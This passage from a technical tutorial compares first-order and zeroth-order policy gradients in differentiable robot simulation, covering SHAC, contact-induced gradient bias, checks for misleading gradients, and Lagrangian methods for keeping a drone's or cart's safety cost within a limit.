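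Suppose the cart's speed has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s and we want to estimate $dx(2)/d\theta$. Both estimators have the correct mean, 1.5. With a single rollout, the standard deviation is 0.025 for the first-order estimate and about 2.2 for the zeroth-order estimate, so the zeroth-order method needs roughly 7,500 times as many rollouts for the same precision. Without the baseline, the zeroth-order estimate's standard deviation is about 22.

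The cause is that each rollout supplies one number, the outcome, and the noise at every step contributed to it. The zeroth-order estimator multiplies the noise at each step by the whole outcome, including the part that other steps caused, and only averaging removes the error. Suh and colleagues prove the bound

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_0] \le \frac{B_V^2 B_\pi^2}{N}\cdot\frac{Hn}{\sigma^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the dimension of the noise at each step, $B_V$ a bound on the total reward or cost, and $B_\pi$ a bound on the policy's derivative. For the drone, $Hn$ is 300 × 4 = 1,200. For a simulated human body with 152 muscles and 1,000 steps, it is 152,000.

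The bound doesn't contain the model's derivatives, but the variance of the first-order estimate depends on them and can exceed that of the zeroth-order estimate. Suh and colleagues show that for a double pendulum, a chaotic system in which tiny differences grow quickly, the zeroth-order estimate is more precise beyond a certain rollout length. First-order estimates can also be systematically wrong where the simulated motion jumps, as in collisions.

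### Why long rollouts cause trouble

The backward pass needs the Jacobians at the states the rollout visited, so the program has to store each step's intermediate results until the pass reaches that step. Memory use therefore grows with the length of the rollout and the number of simulations running in parallel. A zeroth-order method can discard most of these results during the rollout.

The size of the gradient is a worse problem. The effect of an early state on a late one is a product of one matrix per step:

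$$\frac{ds_T}{ds_t} = \prod_{k=t}^{T-1}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_k} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_k)}{\partial s_k}\right),$$

with later steps on the left. For the cart with θ = 0.5, every factor is 0.75. After 32 steps the product is about 0.0001, and after 300 steps it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁸. If θ is −0.2, so that the cart drives away from its target, every factor is 1.1. The product is then 21 after 32 steps and 2.6 × 10¹² after 300. An untrained policy may well start with the wrong sign.

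These derivatives are correct. The cart's starting position does stop mattering when the controller keeps correcting it, and a runaway cart is extremely sensitive. But a gradient of 10¹² is accurate only for extremely small parameter changes, and any useful step is far larger.

In *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022) varied one weight of a trained policy for a walking humanoid and plotted the result over 1,000-step rollouts. The curve was jagged and discontinuous, and the gradient norm exceeded one million. They also tested backpropagation through time (BPTT) on shorter stretches of 64 or 128 steps. It learned to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, which involves no contact, but failed on every task with contact. For example, a four-legged robot that was supposed to run learned to stand still, leaning forward.

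### Short-horizon actor-critic

Xu and colleagues' remedy was SHAC, which backpropagates through short windows of the rollout and uses a second neural network, the critic, to estimate the reward after each window ends.

1. The program runs $N$ simulations in parallel for $h$ steps. Each continues from the state in which its previous window ended. Xu and colleagues mostly used 64 simulations and 32 steps, so a 1,000-step task takes about 31 windows.
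2. It computes the objective

$$J = \frac{1}{Nh}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t r(s_t^i,a_t^i) + \gamma^h V(s_h^i)\right],$$

where γ is the discount factor and $V$, the terminal value function, is the critic's estimate of the discounted reward from the window's last state onward.

3. It runs the backward pass from the end of the window to its beginning. The slope of $V$ at the last state takes the place of everything that would have come later. The pass stops at the start of the window, so the product of Jacobians never has more than $h$ factors.
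4. It changes the policy parameters by one step of Adam, a standard optimiser.
5. It computes a target value for every state in the window. Let $G_t^k$ be the discounted reward over the next $k$ steps plus the critic's estimate for the state reached then. The target is a weighted average over different values of $k$:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{h-t-1}\lambda^{k-1}G_t^k + \lambda^{h-t-1}G_t^{h-t}.$$

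Estimates with small $k$ rely heavily on the critic, which may be wrong, while those with large $k$ rely on simulated rewards, which vary more from run to run. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

6. It fits $V$ to these targets by least squares. Steps 2 and 5 use a copy of $V$ that follows the fitted one gradually, which keeps the targets from jumping.

Without the critic, a simulated runner could gain reward by diving forwards in the last few steps of each window, since the fall would come after the window ended. When Xu and colleagues removed the critic on four tasks, the policies learned none of them. SHAC handles only reward, so a limit on safety cost would require another critic to predict the cost beyond the window.

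### The 2022 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested SHAC on six simulated tasks, from the pole on a cart to a humanoid lower body driven by 152 muscles. They mainly compared it with PPO and soft actor-critic, the zeroth-order methods from the household battery comparison. They ran every method on the same type of graphics processor, tuned each one separately and averaged its results over five runs.

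SHAC's advantage was largest on the muscle-driven body. It matched PPO's best result in about 35 minutes and 1.7 million simulated steps. PPO took more than 17 times as long and 382 times as many steps, and soft actor-critic was slower still. After an hour and a half, SHAC's policy earned twice the reward of the best zeroth-order policy.

The gap between 17 and 382 arises because each simulated step took SHAC over twenty times as long as it took PPO. This is partly because SHAC's backward pass took about twice as long as the forward simulation. PPO also ran 1,024 simulations in parallel, which presumably made fuller use of the processor. On the simplest task, the zeroth-order methods were competitive in training time, and PPO was generally ahead at the start of training.

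*Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* reports that, in its detailed drone simulator, SHAC trained the policy but PPO failed to, even after careful tuning.

### Successors to SHAC

SHAC's window has a fixed length, although some stretches of motion are much harder to differentiate through than others. Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, show that the gap between a first-order estimate and a zeroth-order one is at most

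$$H B_r B_\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + B_f^{\,H-1}\right),$$

where $H$ is the length of the window and $B_r$, $B_\pi$ and $B_f$ bound the derivatives of the reward, the policy and the model. When a foot strikes hard ground, $B_f$ is large, and the bound grows exponentially with every further step.

The first version ended each window at a hard contact. This doesn't suit parallel training, because the simulations stop at different times. The final version, adaptive horizon actor-critic (AHAC), uses one window length for all simulations. It sets a limit on the size of the contact derivatives at each step, attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each limit, and uses the multipliers to adjust the window length during training.

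Across five walking and running tasks, AHAC earned 40% more reward than PPO. On the muscle-driven body, SHAC earned 44% more than PPO, and AHAC earned 64% more than PPO. For the four-legged robot, Georgiev and colleagues trained PPO and soft actor-critic on 100 times as many samples and for ten times as long, and both still earned less reward than AHAC. Most of the improvement over SHAC came from adapting the window. Fixing it at 29 steps, the length AHAC had converged to, helped less.

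*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation (2024)* introduces soft analytic policy optimisation (SAPO), which keeps the first-order gradients but also rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. According to Walter and colleagues, this reward is meant to help the policy escape local optima, such as the one in which the four-legged robot learned to stand still. SAPO was built for soft and deformable objects, which are slow to simulate, and it outperformed the methods it was compared with for the same number of simulated steps. Its policies take as input the positions of particles inside the simulated objects, which no sensor on a real machine could supply.

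You et al. adapted SHAC to policies that take camera images as input. The full gradient includes the effect of the robot's state on every pixel, which takes a lot of computation. They leave those terms out and treat each image as fixed. The remaining gradient still accounts for how actions move the robot, and in their tests it usually pointed in roughly the same direction as the full gradient. A humanoid learned to run from images within four hours on one graphics processor.

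### Analytic gradients and PPO on four tasks

Deng compared PPO with first-order training, which he calls analytic policy gradients, using the same network design and optimiser for both. The tasks were to move a point along a line to a target, steer a point around two circular obstacles, push a T-shaped block into place, and move the hand of a seven-joint robot arm to a given position and orientation. In the table, a higher return is better, and the last two columns count what each method used to reach a set return.

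| Task | Final return, PPO | Final return, analytic | Simulated steps, PPO / analytic | Policy updates, PPO / analytic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point on a line | −7.14 | −5.66 | 69,120 / 38,400 | 2,150 / 320 |
| Point among obstacles | −64.89 | −14.59 | 263,360 / 192,000 | 1,104 / 120 |
| T-shaped block | −12.29 | 0.29 | 147,456 / 138,240 | 560 / 144 |
| Robot arm | −0.09 | 0.73 | 1,000,000 / 230,400 | 3,824 / 240 |

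Analytic gradients gave the better final return on all four tasks. The savings in simulated steps are less impressive, at only 6% on the block task. Some of the step counts are also hard to interpret. PPO's average return on the arm task never came close to the required 0.5, and Deng records the whole training budget as the count when a method falls short. On the obstacle task, the required return of −10 was better than either method's final average.

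The tasks also favour first-order training because none involves contact. The "pushing" applies force directly to the block, and the obstacles are modelled as a smooth penalty in the reward. PPO ran only four simulations in parallel, far fewer than the 1,024 that Xu and colleagues used. Deng reports no training times, so the results don't show which method would finish first.

### Training times on a humanoid robot

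In *∇Mimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) give training times for a much harder problem. They trained one policy to make a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, imitate 40 recordings of human movement. A score of 1 means perfect imitation.

The published version of SHAC failed within four minutes in all three runs. Its built-in check stopped training because the gradient had exploded. Lu and Chen examined such failures and found that nearly all the gradients in the batch were normal, but a single one was at least two billion times the median. Scaling down every gradient in the batch to compensate would have reduced the useful ones to almost nothing.

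Their method, ∇Mimic, shrinks only the outliers. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to one action in one simulation, it becomes

$$g_i \times \min\left(1,\; \frac{3 \times \text{median}_j \lVert g_j \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right),$$

so no gradient exceeds three times the median, and each keeps its direction. The program then moves every action a small, fixed distance on average along its gradient and trains the policy to reproduce the improved actions. Without the clipping, every run of the final version collapsed.

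The table compares ∇Mimic with SHAC, PPO, and InstantTrack, which differentiates a learned model instead of the simulator. SHAC's check was relaxed here so that training could continue.

| Method | Time to reach 0.721 | Time to reach 0.866 | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇Mimic | 1.5 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 0.929 |
| InstantTrack | 1.5 minutes | 33 minutes | 0.890 |
| SHAC, check relaxed | under 30 minutes | not reached | 0.820 after 3 hours |
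| PPO | about 5 hours | not reached | 0.721 after 6 hours |

The PPO row comes from a single run. Three longer PPO runs, equivalent to 14 to 17 hours, reached 0.782. ∇Mimic needed 81 million simulated steps to score 0.82, while PPO used 17 billion in six hours without reaching that score.

Part of this speed comes from the simulator, which Lu and Chen wrote for this one robot. It advances 4,096 copies by one control step in 1.23 milliseconds, or 1.78 milliseconds when it also computes the gradient. The backward pass therefore takes less time than the simulation, whereas in 2022 it took twice as long. PPO ran on the same simulator, so the fast forward simulation doesn't explain ∇Mimic's lead. But an engineer with a different robot would have to build a comparable simulator first.

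### How long should the window be?

Xu and colleagues got the best results on the four-legged robot with windows of 16 or 32 steps, while Lu and Chen got theirs with 64. In Lu and Chen's experiments, training with 128 steps was stable but slow, and every run with 16 steps diverged because the critic's estimates grew uncontrollably. Deng saw a similar failure among the obstacles, where training with a critic and 10-step windows produced a policy that never reached the goal. That was a single run, but it fits the explanation that shorter windows make the policy depend more on the critic, whose estimates are poor early in training.

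Deng's alternative to the critic succeeded in 90% of tests with 10-step windows. It adds the rewards observed after the window as constants, which don't affect the gradient, so each update optimises only the reward within its window. This is enough when every step towards the goal earns a reward, as in Deng's task, but the method is close to the version without a critic that failed for Xu and colleagues.

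The length of the window determines which accidents the gradient can take into account directly. Thirty-two steps of the drone simulation last about one second. If a legged robot scuffs its foot and falls two seconds later, a one-second window that contains the scuff does not contain the fall, and only a critic can connect them. A longer window would include both, but the gradients would be more extreme. Lu and Chen expect the same difficulty with rewards that arrive seconds later, and warn that first-order methods may not be worthwhile there.

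## When gradients through the model mislead

Short windows keep gradients from growing without limit, but a one-second window can still contain a collision. Where the simulated motion or the safety cost jumps, automatic differentiation can return a derivative that is correct for each rollout but wrong for the average over rollouts, even with a perfect model.

### A collision as a step function

Suppose the safety cost is 1 if the drone hits a pillar and 0 if it doesn't, and a single parameter θ sets how close to the pillar the drone flies. Normally distributed noise $w$ with standard deviation σ shifts its path, and it hits the pillar when $\theta + w \ge 0$. The cost of one rollout is then a step function of θ, but the average cost is the probability of a collision, which is smooth. At θ = 0, where half of all flights end in a collision, its slope for σ = 1 is

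$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma} \approx 0.40.$$

Raising θ by 0.1 therefore raises the collision rate from 50% to about 54%. But the cost of each rollout is flat on both sides of the step, so every sampled derivative is zero, and the first-order estimate is zero however many rollouts the program averages. The sample variance is also zero, as Suh and colleagues point out with this example, so the estimate looks perfectly precise.

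The zeroth-order estimate doesn't need a slope, because it only compares the noise in the flights that crashed with the noise in those that didn't. From 100 rollouts, it gives 0.40 with a standard error of 0.06. A safety cost based on distance removes this step, but not jumps in the motion itself.

### When first-order gradients are unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many batches equals the true gradient. Suh and colleagues prove when this holds for policies that have continuous derivatives and add normally distributed noise to their actions. For the zeroth-order estimate, it is enough that the model and the costs grow no faster than a polynomial, and both may contain jumps. The first-order estimate needs two further conditions:

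- The model must be locally Lipschitz, which means that around any point, a small change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- The cost must be continuously differentiable.

Kinks in the model are therefore harmless. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022) gives an example in which the derivative jumps from 0 to 1, as it does when a robot's finger starts to push a box. The average derivative is the share of rollouts in which the finger touches the box, which is the correct gradient.

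A jump in the model can do worse than hide the gradient. Imagine a ball that falls at 1 m/s from height $q_0$, without gravity, and bounces off the floor at the same speed. The simulator moves it by $h$ metres per step and reverses its velocity after the first step that ends below the floor. If that takes $n$ of the $N$ steps, the final height is

$$q_N = q_0 + (N - 2n)h.$$

Automatic differentiation treats $n$ as a constant and returns +1. This omits the change in $n$, which rises by one whenever $q_0$ rises by $h$. The derivative should be −1, because a ball released 10 cm higher reaches the floor a tenth of a second later and ends up 10 cm lower. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, simulated this kind of bounce and found that the sign stayed wrong at every step size. The known fix is to compute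 the exact time of impact within the step and differentiate that too.

The repair helps only if contact happens. Suh and colleagues used this repair in a tennis task, where a paddle has to bounce a ball to a target. The policy trained with first-order gradients still missed many balls, because a ball either hits the paddle or flies past it.

### Empirical bias

Many simulators replace each jump with a steep but continuous slope. This satisfies the conditions above, so the first-order estimate is unbiased again, but its average is accurate only over very many batches.

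Suh and colleagues illustrate this problem, which they call empirical bias, with a random variable that equals 1/β with probability β and is otherwise zero. Its mean is 1 for any β, and its variance is 1/β − 1. If β = 0.001, a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing only zeros, which makes both the sample mean and the sample variance zero. Every other batch has a mean of at least 10, so no batch of this size has a mean close to 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 100,000 samples.

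Friction behaves the same way. It reverses direction when a sliding object does, and simulators usually spread this reversal over a narrow range of speeds. If we replace the step in the drone example with a ramp of width 0.01, the slope on the ramp is 100, and about one in 250 noisy rollouts lands on it. About two out of three batches of 100 rollouts miss the ramp and give a gradient of exactly zero.

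Lu and Chen kept their humanoid training stable by clipping any gradient far above the median. Clipping would not help on the ramp, because it would shrink the rare large gradients that provide all of the signal.

Empirical bias can change which policy training finds, as well as how long it takes. In another of Suh and colleagues' examples, a ball has to strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible. The best place to hit is close to the point beyond which the ball misses the bar. First-order gradients pushed the solution past that point, where it got stuck. With zeroth-order gradients, the solution settled at a safe distance because some of the noisy samples missed the bar. When a drone saves time by cutting close to a pillar, the same error could push its path into the pillar.

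### Stiffness

A model is stiff when a small change in the state produces a very large force, as in a contact modelled by a hard spring. The model's derivative grows with the spring constant, and so does the variance of the first-order estimate. Large gradients are common in this case, so they show up in the sample variance.

Suh and colleagues optimised the forces on a block that pushes a second block towards a goal over 200 steps. First-order gradients did better with a spring constant of 10, but zeroth-order gradients did better with a constant of 1,000. Smaller time steps reduce this problem but take more computation.

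### Chaos

As with the runaway cart, gradients in a chaotic system can grow even if no single step has a large derivative, because they contain the product of many steps' Jacobians. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) notes that this growth can start once some of the Jacobians' eigenvalues exceed one in magnitude.

The average outcome may still change gently. Suppose the outcome is $\theta + 0.01\sin(1000\,\theta)$, a straight line with a tiny, fast ripple, and the noise in θ has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise averages out the ripple, so the true slope of the average is 1, but the sampled derivatives range from −9 to 11. Their standard deviation is 7.1, compared with 1.4 for the zeroth-order estimate, so the first-order method needs 25 times as many rollouts for the same precision. Short windows help because the ripple has fewer steps to build up, and SHAC's critic provides a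 smoother estimate of the return after the window.

### Contact

Contact combines several difficulties, which *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates in its survey of differentiable simulators. A foot on the floor can stick, slide or lift off, and the derivative changes abruptly between these modes. A change in the policy can also alter when contacts happen and in what order, as with the bouncing ball. Finally, contact can destroy information. A ball that has come to rest on a table lies in the same place whatever height it fell from, so the true derivative of its resting position with respect to that height is zero, and no method of differentiation can change this.

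Gradients also vanish before contact. Paulus and colleagues give the example of a billiard shot that should move the black ball to a target. If the white ball misses the black ball, a slightly different shot misses too, so the derivative is zero. The same happens when a simulated drone narrowly misses a pillar, because collision forces don't affect its flight until it touches the pillar.

The choice of contact model also matters. *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts* (Zhong, Han and Brikis, 2022) compared four common contact formulations and found that their gradients were not always correct.

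### Realistic contact or smooth gradients?

The obvious remedy is to make contact softer, but then the policy learns to walk on a floor that doesn't exist. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, measured this with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Their simulator multiplies the contact force by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa d}},$$

where $d$ is how deep the foot has sunk into the floor (negative if it is above the floor) and κ sets the stiffness. With $d$ in metres, a foot 1 cm above the floor already receives 38% of the full force at κ = 50, but only 5% at κ = 300. They trained policies to run, jump, fight and dance, and then tested each one five times in MuJoCo, a widely used robot simulator with a different contact model.

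| Stiffness κ | Falls in 20 test runs | Extra sinking of the feet during training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10.6–13.5 mm |
| 100 | 16 | 8.1–10.8 mm |
| 300 | 0 | 2.9–3.4 mm |

Ordinary SHAC stalled at a low reward with stiff contact. Aditya and colleagues therefore smooth the gradient only where contact is hard. When the force on a foot exceeds 400 N, the program makes ten copies of the robot, shifts the foot in each by about a centimetre, simulates them for two control steps and continues from their average. Training needed less than a tenth of the samples that PPO used, and the policies worked on a real G1 without further training. The method requires a continuous contact model, and it could need more computation than PPO on tasks with constant hard contact.

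Another option is to keep realistic contact in the simulation and soften it only in the backward pass. Paulus and colleagues add small artificial forces there between objects that aren't touching, which give the missed billiard shot a useful gradient. If the same forces acted in the simulation, a four-legged robot would hover above the ground. *DiffContact* (2026) also simulates hard contact and relaxes it only for the gradient. However, Shu and colleagues note that the result need not be the gradient of any objective, so the usual convergence guarantees don't apply.

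Paulus and colleagues also improve the gradients of stiff spring-like contacts by automatically shortening the time step when a collision occurs. On a bouncing cube, this reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same amount of computation. This method doesn't work for the instantaneous bounce described earlier, where the gradient has the wrong sign at any step size.

Even accurate gradients don't guarantee a robust policy. *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) trained a four-legged robot with SHAC and PPO, then changed the contact stiffness and damping. SHAC's policy reached a higher peak reward than PPO's, but its performance fell faster as the stiffness and damping moved away from their training values.

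Smoothing error, like any other model error, must be bounded for safety. In *Certifiable Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, Li and Chou (2026) optimise with gradients from smoothed contact but enclose the smoothing error in reachable sets. Their method guaranteed that the constraints held in tasks such as pushing and rotating objects, and came closer to the goals than the methods they compared it with.

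### Mixing the two estimates

A training program can also compute both estimates and combine them:

$$\hat g_\alpha = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Inverse-variance weighting chooses α to make the combination as precise as possible. If $\hat v_0$ and $\hat v_1$ are the sample variances of the zeroth-order and first-order estimates, and their errors are uncorrelated, the best choice is

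$$\alpha^* = \frac{\hat v_0}{\hat v_0 + \hat v_1}.$$

With variances of 4 and 1, α* is 0.8 and the combined variance is 0.8, lower than either estimate alone. This weighting works well under stiffness and chaos, where the first-order variance is visibly large. It fails completely in the collision example because the first-order variance is zero, so α* is 1 and the program relies entirely on a gradient of zero.

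Suh and colleagues therefore add a bias check. Let $B = \lVert \hat g_1 - \hat g_0 \rVert$ be the disagreement between the two estimates, ε a confidence bound on the error of the zeroth-order estimate, and γ the largest error the user will accept. The program uses the largest α up to α* that satisfies

$$\varepsilon + \alpha B \le \gamma.$$

In the collision example, $B$ is about 0.40. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, α drops from 1 to 0.25 and the combined gradient is 0.30, within the accepted error. If ε exceeds γ, the program uses only the zeroth-order estimate.

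The method avoided the failures of first-order gradients on the momentum, friction and tennis tasks. On the friction task, first-order optimisation was initially faster, but its performance collapsed after one object slid off the other.

However, γ is hard to choose. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments and needed values from 0.005 to at least 10 million, depending on the task. The right value also depends on the batch size. With few rollouts, ε is large and the method stops using first-order gradients just when their low variance would be most useful.

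### A test for discontinuities

Onoda and colleagues replace the bias check with a test based on how much the outcomes vary. If the outcomes differ widely between rollouts and the average slope doesn't account for it, the slopes themselves should differ too. If they don't, the batch has probably missed a jump. The program uses inverse-variance weighting only if

$$\hat v_1 + \varepsilon_v \;\ge\; 2(1-c)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f]}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\lVert \overline{\nabla f}\rVert^2,$$

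and otherwise sets α to zero. Here $f$ is the outcome of a rollout, $\overline{\nabla f}$ the average first-order gradient, $\hat v_1$ the sample variance of the individual gradients and $\varepsilon_v$ an allowance for sampling error. The constant $c$ sets how far the outcome may depart from a quadratic function.

In the collision example, the outcome is 1 in half the rollouts and 0 in the other half, so its variance is 0.25. With $c = 0.3$, the right-hand side is 0.35. The left-hand side is zero apart from the allowance, so the test fails and the program correctly uses the zeroth-order estimate. For a smooth outcome such as $3\theta$, the gradients don't vary either, but the average slope explains all the variation, so the right-hand side is −5.4 and the test passes.

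The same value of $c$ worked on every task from the 2022 paper, and any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave much the same performance on the pushing, friction and tennis tasks. In the task of throwing a ball past a wall, the test still detected the discontinuity with ten samples, whereas Suh and colleagues' method had fallen back on zeroth-order gradients everywhere. The two methods reached the same final performance on tennis.

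The test needs rollouts on both sides of the jump. If one flight in 10,000 hits a pillar, a batch of 100 will almost certainly contain no collision, so the outcomes won't vary and the test will pass. The zeroth-order estimate gets no information about collisions from that batch either.

### Weighting each step separately

A single α for the whole rollout is crude, because a foot may strike the ground at one step and swing freely at the next. Onoda and colleagues calculate a separate weight for each time step $t$ and each component $a$ of the action:

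$$\hat\alpha_{t,a} = \frac{\hat v_{0,t,a}}{\hat v_{0,t,a} + \hat v_{1,t,a}}.$$

The method estimates the variances across the parallel simulations at each step, so it needs no extra rollouts. Suppose the zeroth-order variance is 9 throughout. If the first-order variance is 1 while the foot is in the air and 81 at impact, the first-order weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for that step and then recovers. The method combines the gradients with respect to the actions, then backpropagates the result through the policy network.

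They tested this on three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, making a four-legged robot run (Ant) and making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper). To provoke bias, they made contacts 10 times stiffer than usual in Ant and 50 times stiffer in Hopper. On the pole task, every method that used first-order gradients did about equally well. On Ant and Hopper, per-step weighting earned the highest reward, ahead of ordinary inverse-variance weighting. Using only one type of gradient worked poorly on Ant, while zeroth-order gradients beat first-order ones on Hopper.

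Suh and colleagues' bias check did not consistently improve on plain inverse-variance weighting on Ant or Hopper, even with γ varied from 10 to a million. Onoda and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle on these tasks was variance, not empirical bias.

That seems right for these tasks, but the evidence is indirect. Onoda and colleagues consider the 2022 bias check noisy, so its failure to help is weak evidence that there was no bias. They didn't run their own discontinuity test on the three tasks, which would have been more informative.

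The tasks also leave out most of what matters for safety, because they measure only reward and include no safety cost, obstacles or limits that a policy could cross. A running robot touches the ground in nearly every rollout, so hard contacts show up in the sample variance, but a crash that happens once in a thousand flights is much closer to the 1/β variable. An engineer who trains against a collision cost should therefore still check for bias, even if the reward gradient behaves well.

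### Checks to run before training

Comparing the first-order and zeroth-order gradient estimates on the same batch can reveal a misleading gradient. Suh and colleagues did this with a one-step cost, which keeps the zeroth-order noise low. The estimates should differ by no more than two or three standard errors of the zeroth-order estimate. The first-order standard error is unsuitable for this check because it may be zero even when the gradient is wrong. A small batch can hide the problem. In the collision example, the gap is about seven standard errors with 100 rollouts but only two with 10.

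**Finite differences at several step sizes can check the gradient.** The check runs the rollout twice from the same starting state and with the same noise, moving the parameters slightly each way along a random direction. The change in outcome divided by the distance between the two settings should match the first-order gradient in that direction. Very small steps mainly catch programming errors. The bouncing ball passes with a step much smaller than $h$, because the simulated outcome has a slope of +1 there, but fails with a step of 10 cm. The larger step is more useful because it is closer to the size of a real policy update.

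A mismatch isn't always an error. Shu and colleagues explain that many simulators solve each time step approximately, with a fixed number of iterations, but differentiate the exact equation, so the gradient differs from that of the program that ran. If using more solver iterations removes the mismatch, this is the likely cause.

**Halving the time step** can help show whether it was too long for the contacts. If the gradient changes a lot, it probably was, but a gradient that doesn't change may still be wrong, as the bouncing ball example shows.

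**The safety cost needs a separate test near collisions.** The reward may be smooth where the safety cost is not, and a check on flights through open space is weak evidence about flights past a pillar. Starting some rollouts just short of a collision, so that a fair share of them crash, provides crash data for both the discontinuity test and the zeroth-order estimate.

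## Keeping total safety cost below a limit

A change to the policy often raises the reward and the safety cost together. Flying faster, for example, saves time but makes collisions more likely. The training program therefore needs a rule for combining the gradients of reward and cost so that the expected total cost $C$ stays within its limit $b$. It can subtract a penalty with a fixed weight from the reward $R$, adjust that weight during training as a Lagrange multiplier, or restrict each update to parameters whose predicted cost is within the limit.

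We can compare these rules on the cart from the two-step example. Its final position is $x(2) = 2\theta - \theta^2/2$, and its reward, $R = -(2 - x(2))^2$, is highest when it stops at its target 2 m away. Suppose a wall stands just past the 1 m mark. The safety cost is the final position, $C = x(2)$, and the limit is $b = 1$.

### Fixed penalties

With a fixed penalty weight λ, the program maximises $R - \lambda C$, and the cart's best final position satisfies $2(2 - x(2)) = \lambda$. The cart stops exactly at the limit when λ is 2, at 1.25 m when λ is 1.5, and at 0.5 m when λ is 3. An engineer who doesn't know the right weight has to train a policy, check where the cart stops, and try again with a different weight.

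This search can take a lot of computation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe training a neural network with at least half of its weights set to zero. Finding an acceptable penalty took seven full training runs. In another experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 of them did.

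For some problems, no weight works. Ramirez and colleagues minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and π/2, subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$. If ε is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. But the penalised function $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$ has its minimum at π/2 for every weight λ below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for every weight above 1, which is needlessly cautious. This can happen whenever the problem isn't convex, and neural-network training problems are rarely convex.

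Tan and colleagues trained their drone with several fixed weights and with a multiplier, using the same safety cost. With a weight of 4, 99% of test flights hit a pillar. With a weight of 32, only 0.3% did, but just 19% reached the goal. The policy trained with a multiplier reached the goal every time and hit a pillar in 0.4% of flights. Its multiplier started at 8 and ended at 2.29, which is lower than the fixed weight of 4. Perhaps the high early weight pushed the policy towards routes around the pillars, and a lower weight was then enough to keep it on them.

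Fixed weights still make sense for preferences that have no threshold, such as the smoothness of the drone's commands.

### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that the program corrects after measuring the current policy's cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(\theta) - b)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\nabla R - \lambda \nabla C).$$

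Here α and η are step sizes. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise, but never below zero. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0. Ramirez and colleagues found that the correction increased training time by about 5% over a fixed penalty in one experiment and by under 2% in another.

The table shows the cart starting from θ = 0.5, with α = 0.1, η = 1 and an initial multiplier of zero. The multiplier should end at 2, the weight at which the cart stops at the limit.

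| Policy updates so far | Final position (limit 1 m) | Multiplier for the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 2.12 |
| 7 | 1.13 | 2.53 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 2.25 |
| 13 | 0.94 | 1.95 |

Seven policies in a row exceed the limit. After the first violation, the multiplier is only 0.32, so the reward gradient still outweighs the penalty and the cart goes even further past the limit. The multiplier keeps growing while the cart is past the limit, even as the cart's final position improves. It peaks just before the cart gets back within the limit, and the excess weight leaves the cart 15 cm short of the limit.

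*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this with control theory. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which makes it an integral controller. Badly tuned integral controllers oscillate, lagging a quarter of a cycle behind the error they are correcting. A smaller η would reduce the swings but leave the cart past the limit for longer. The convergence proofs the paper cites assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so they allow many unsafe policies during training. If training stops at the wrong point in the cycle, the final policy is unsafe too.

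### Damping the oscillation

The usual remedy adds a term proportional to the current violation. If $v_k = C(\theta_k) - b$ is the violation at update $k$, the multiplier becomes

$$I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + v_k), \qquad \lambda_k = \max(0,\; K_P v_k + K_I I_k).$$

The proportional term $K_P v_k$ responds at once and disappears when the violation does, while the sum $I_k$ supplies the weight that the policy needs permanently. With $K_P = 2$ and $K_I = 1$, the cart's final position peaks at 1.37 m instead of 1.49 m and then approaches the limit without swinging back. After ten updates it is still 3 cm past the limit. On the $\cos x$ problem, Ramirez and colleagues note that the plain multiplier doesn't converge, whereas the proportional-integral version found the right answer at every limit they tested.

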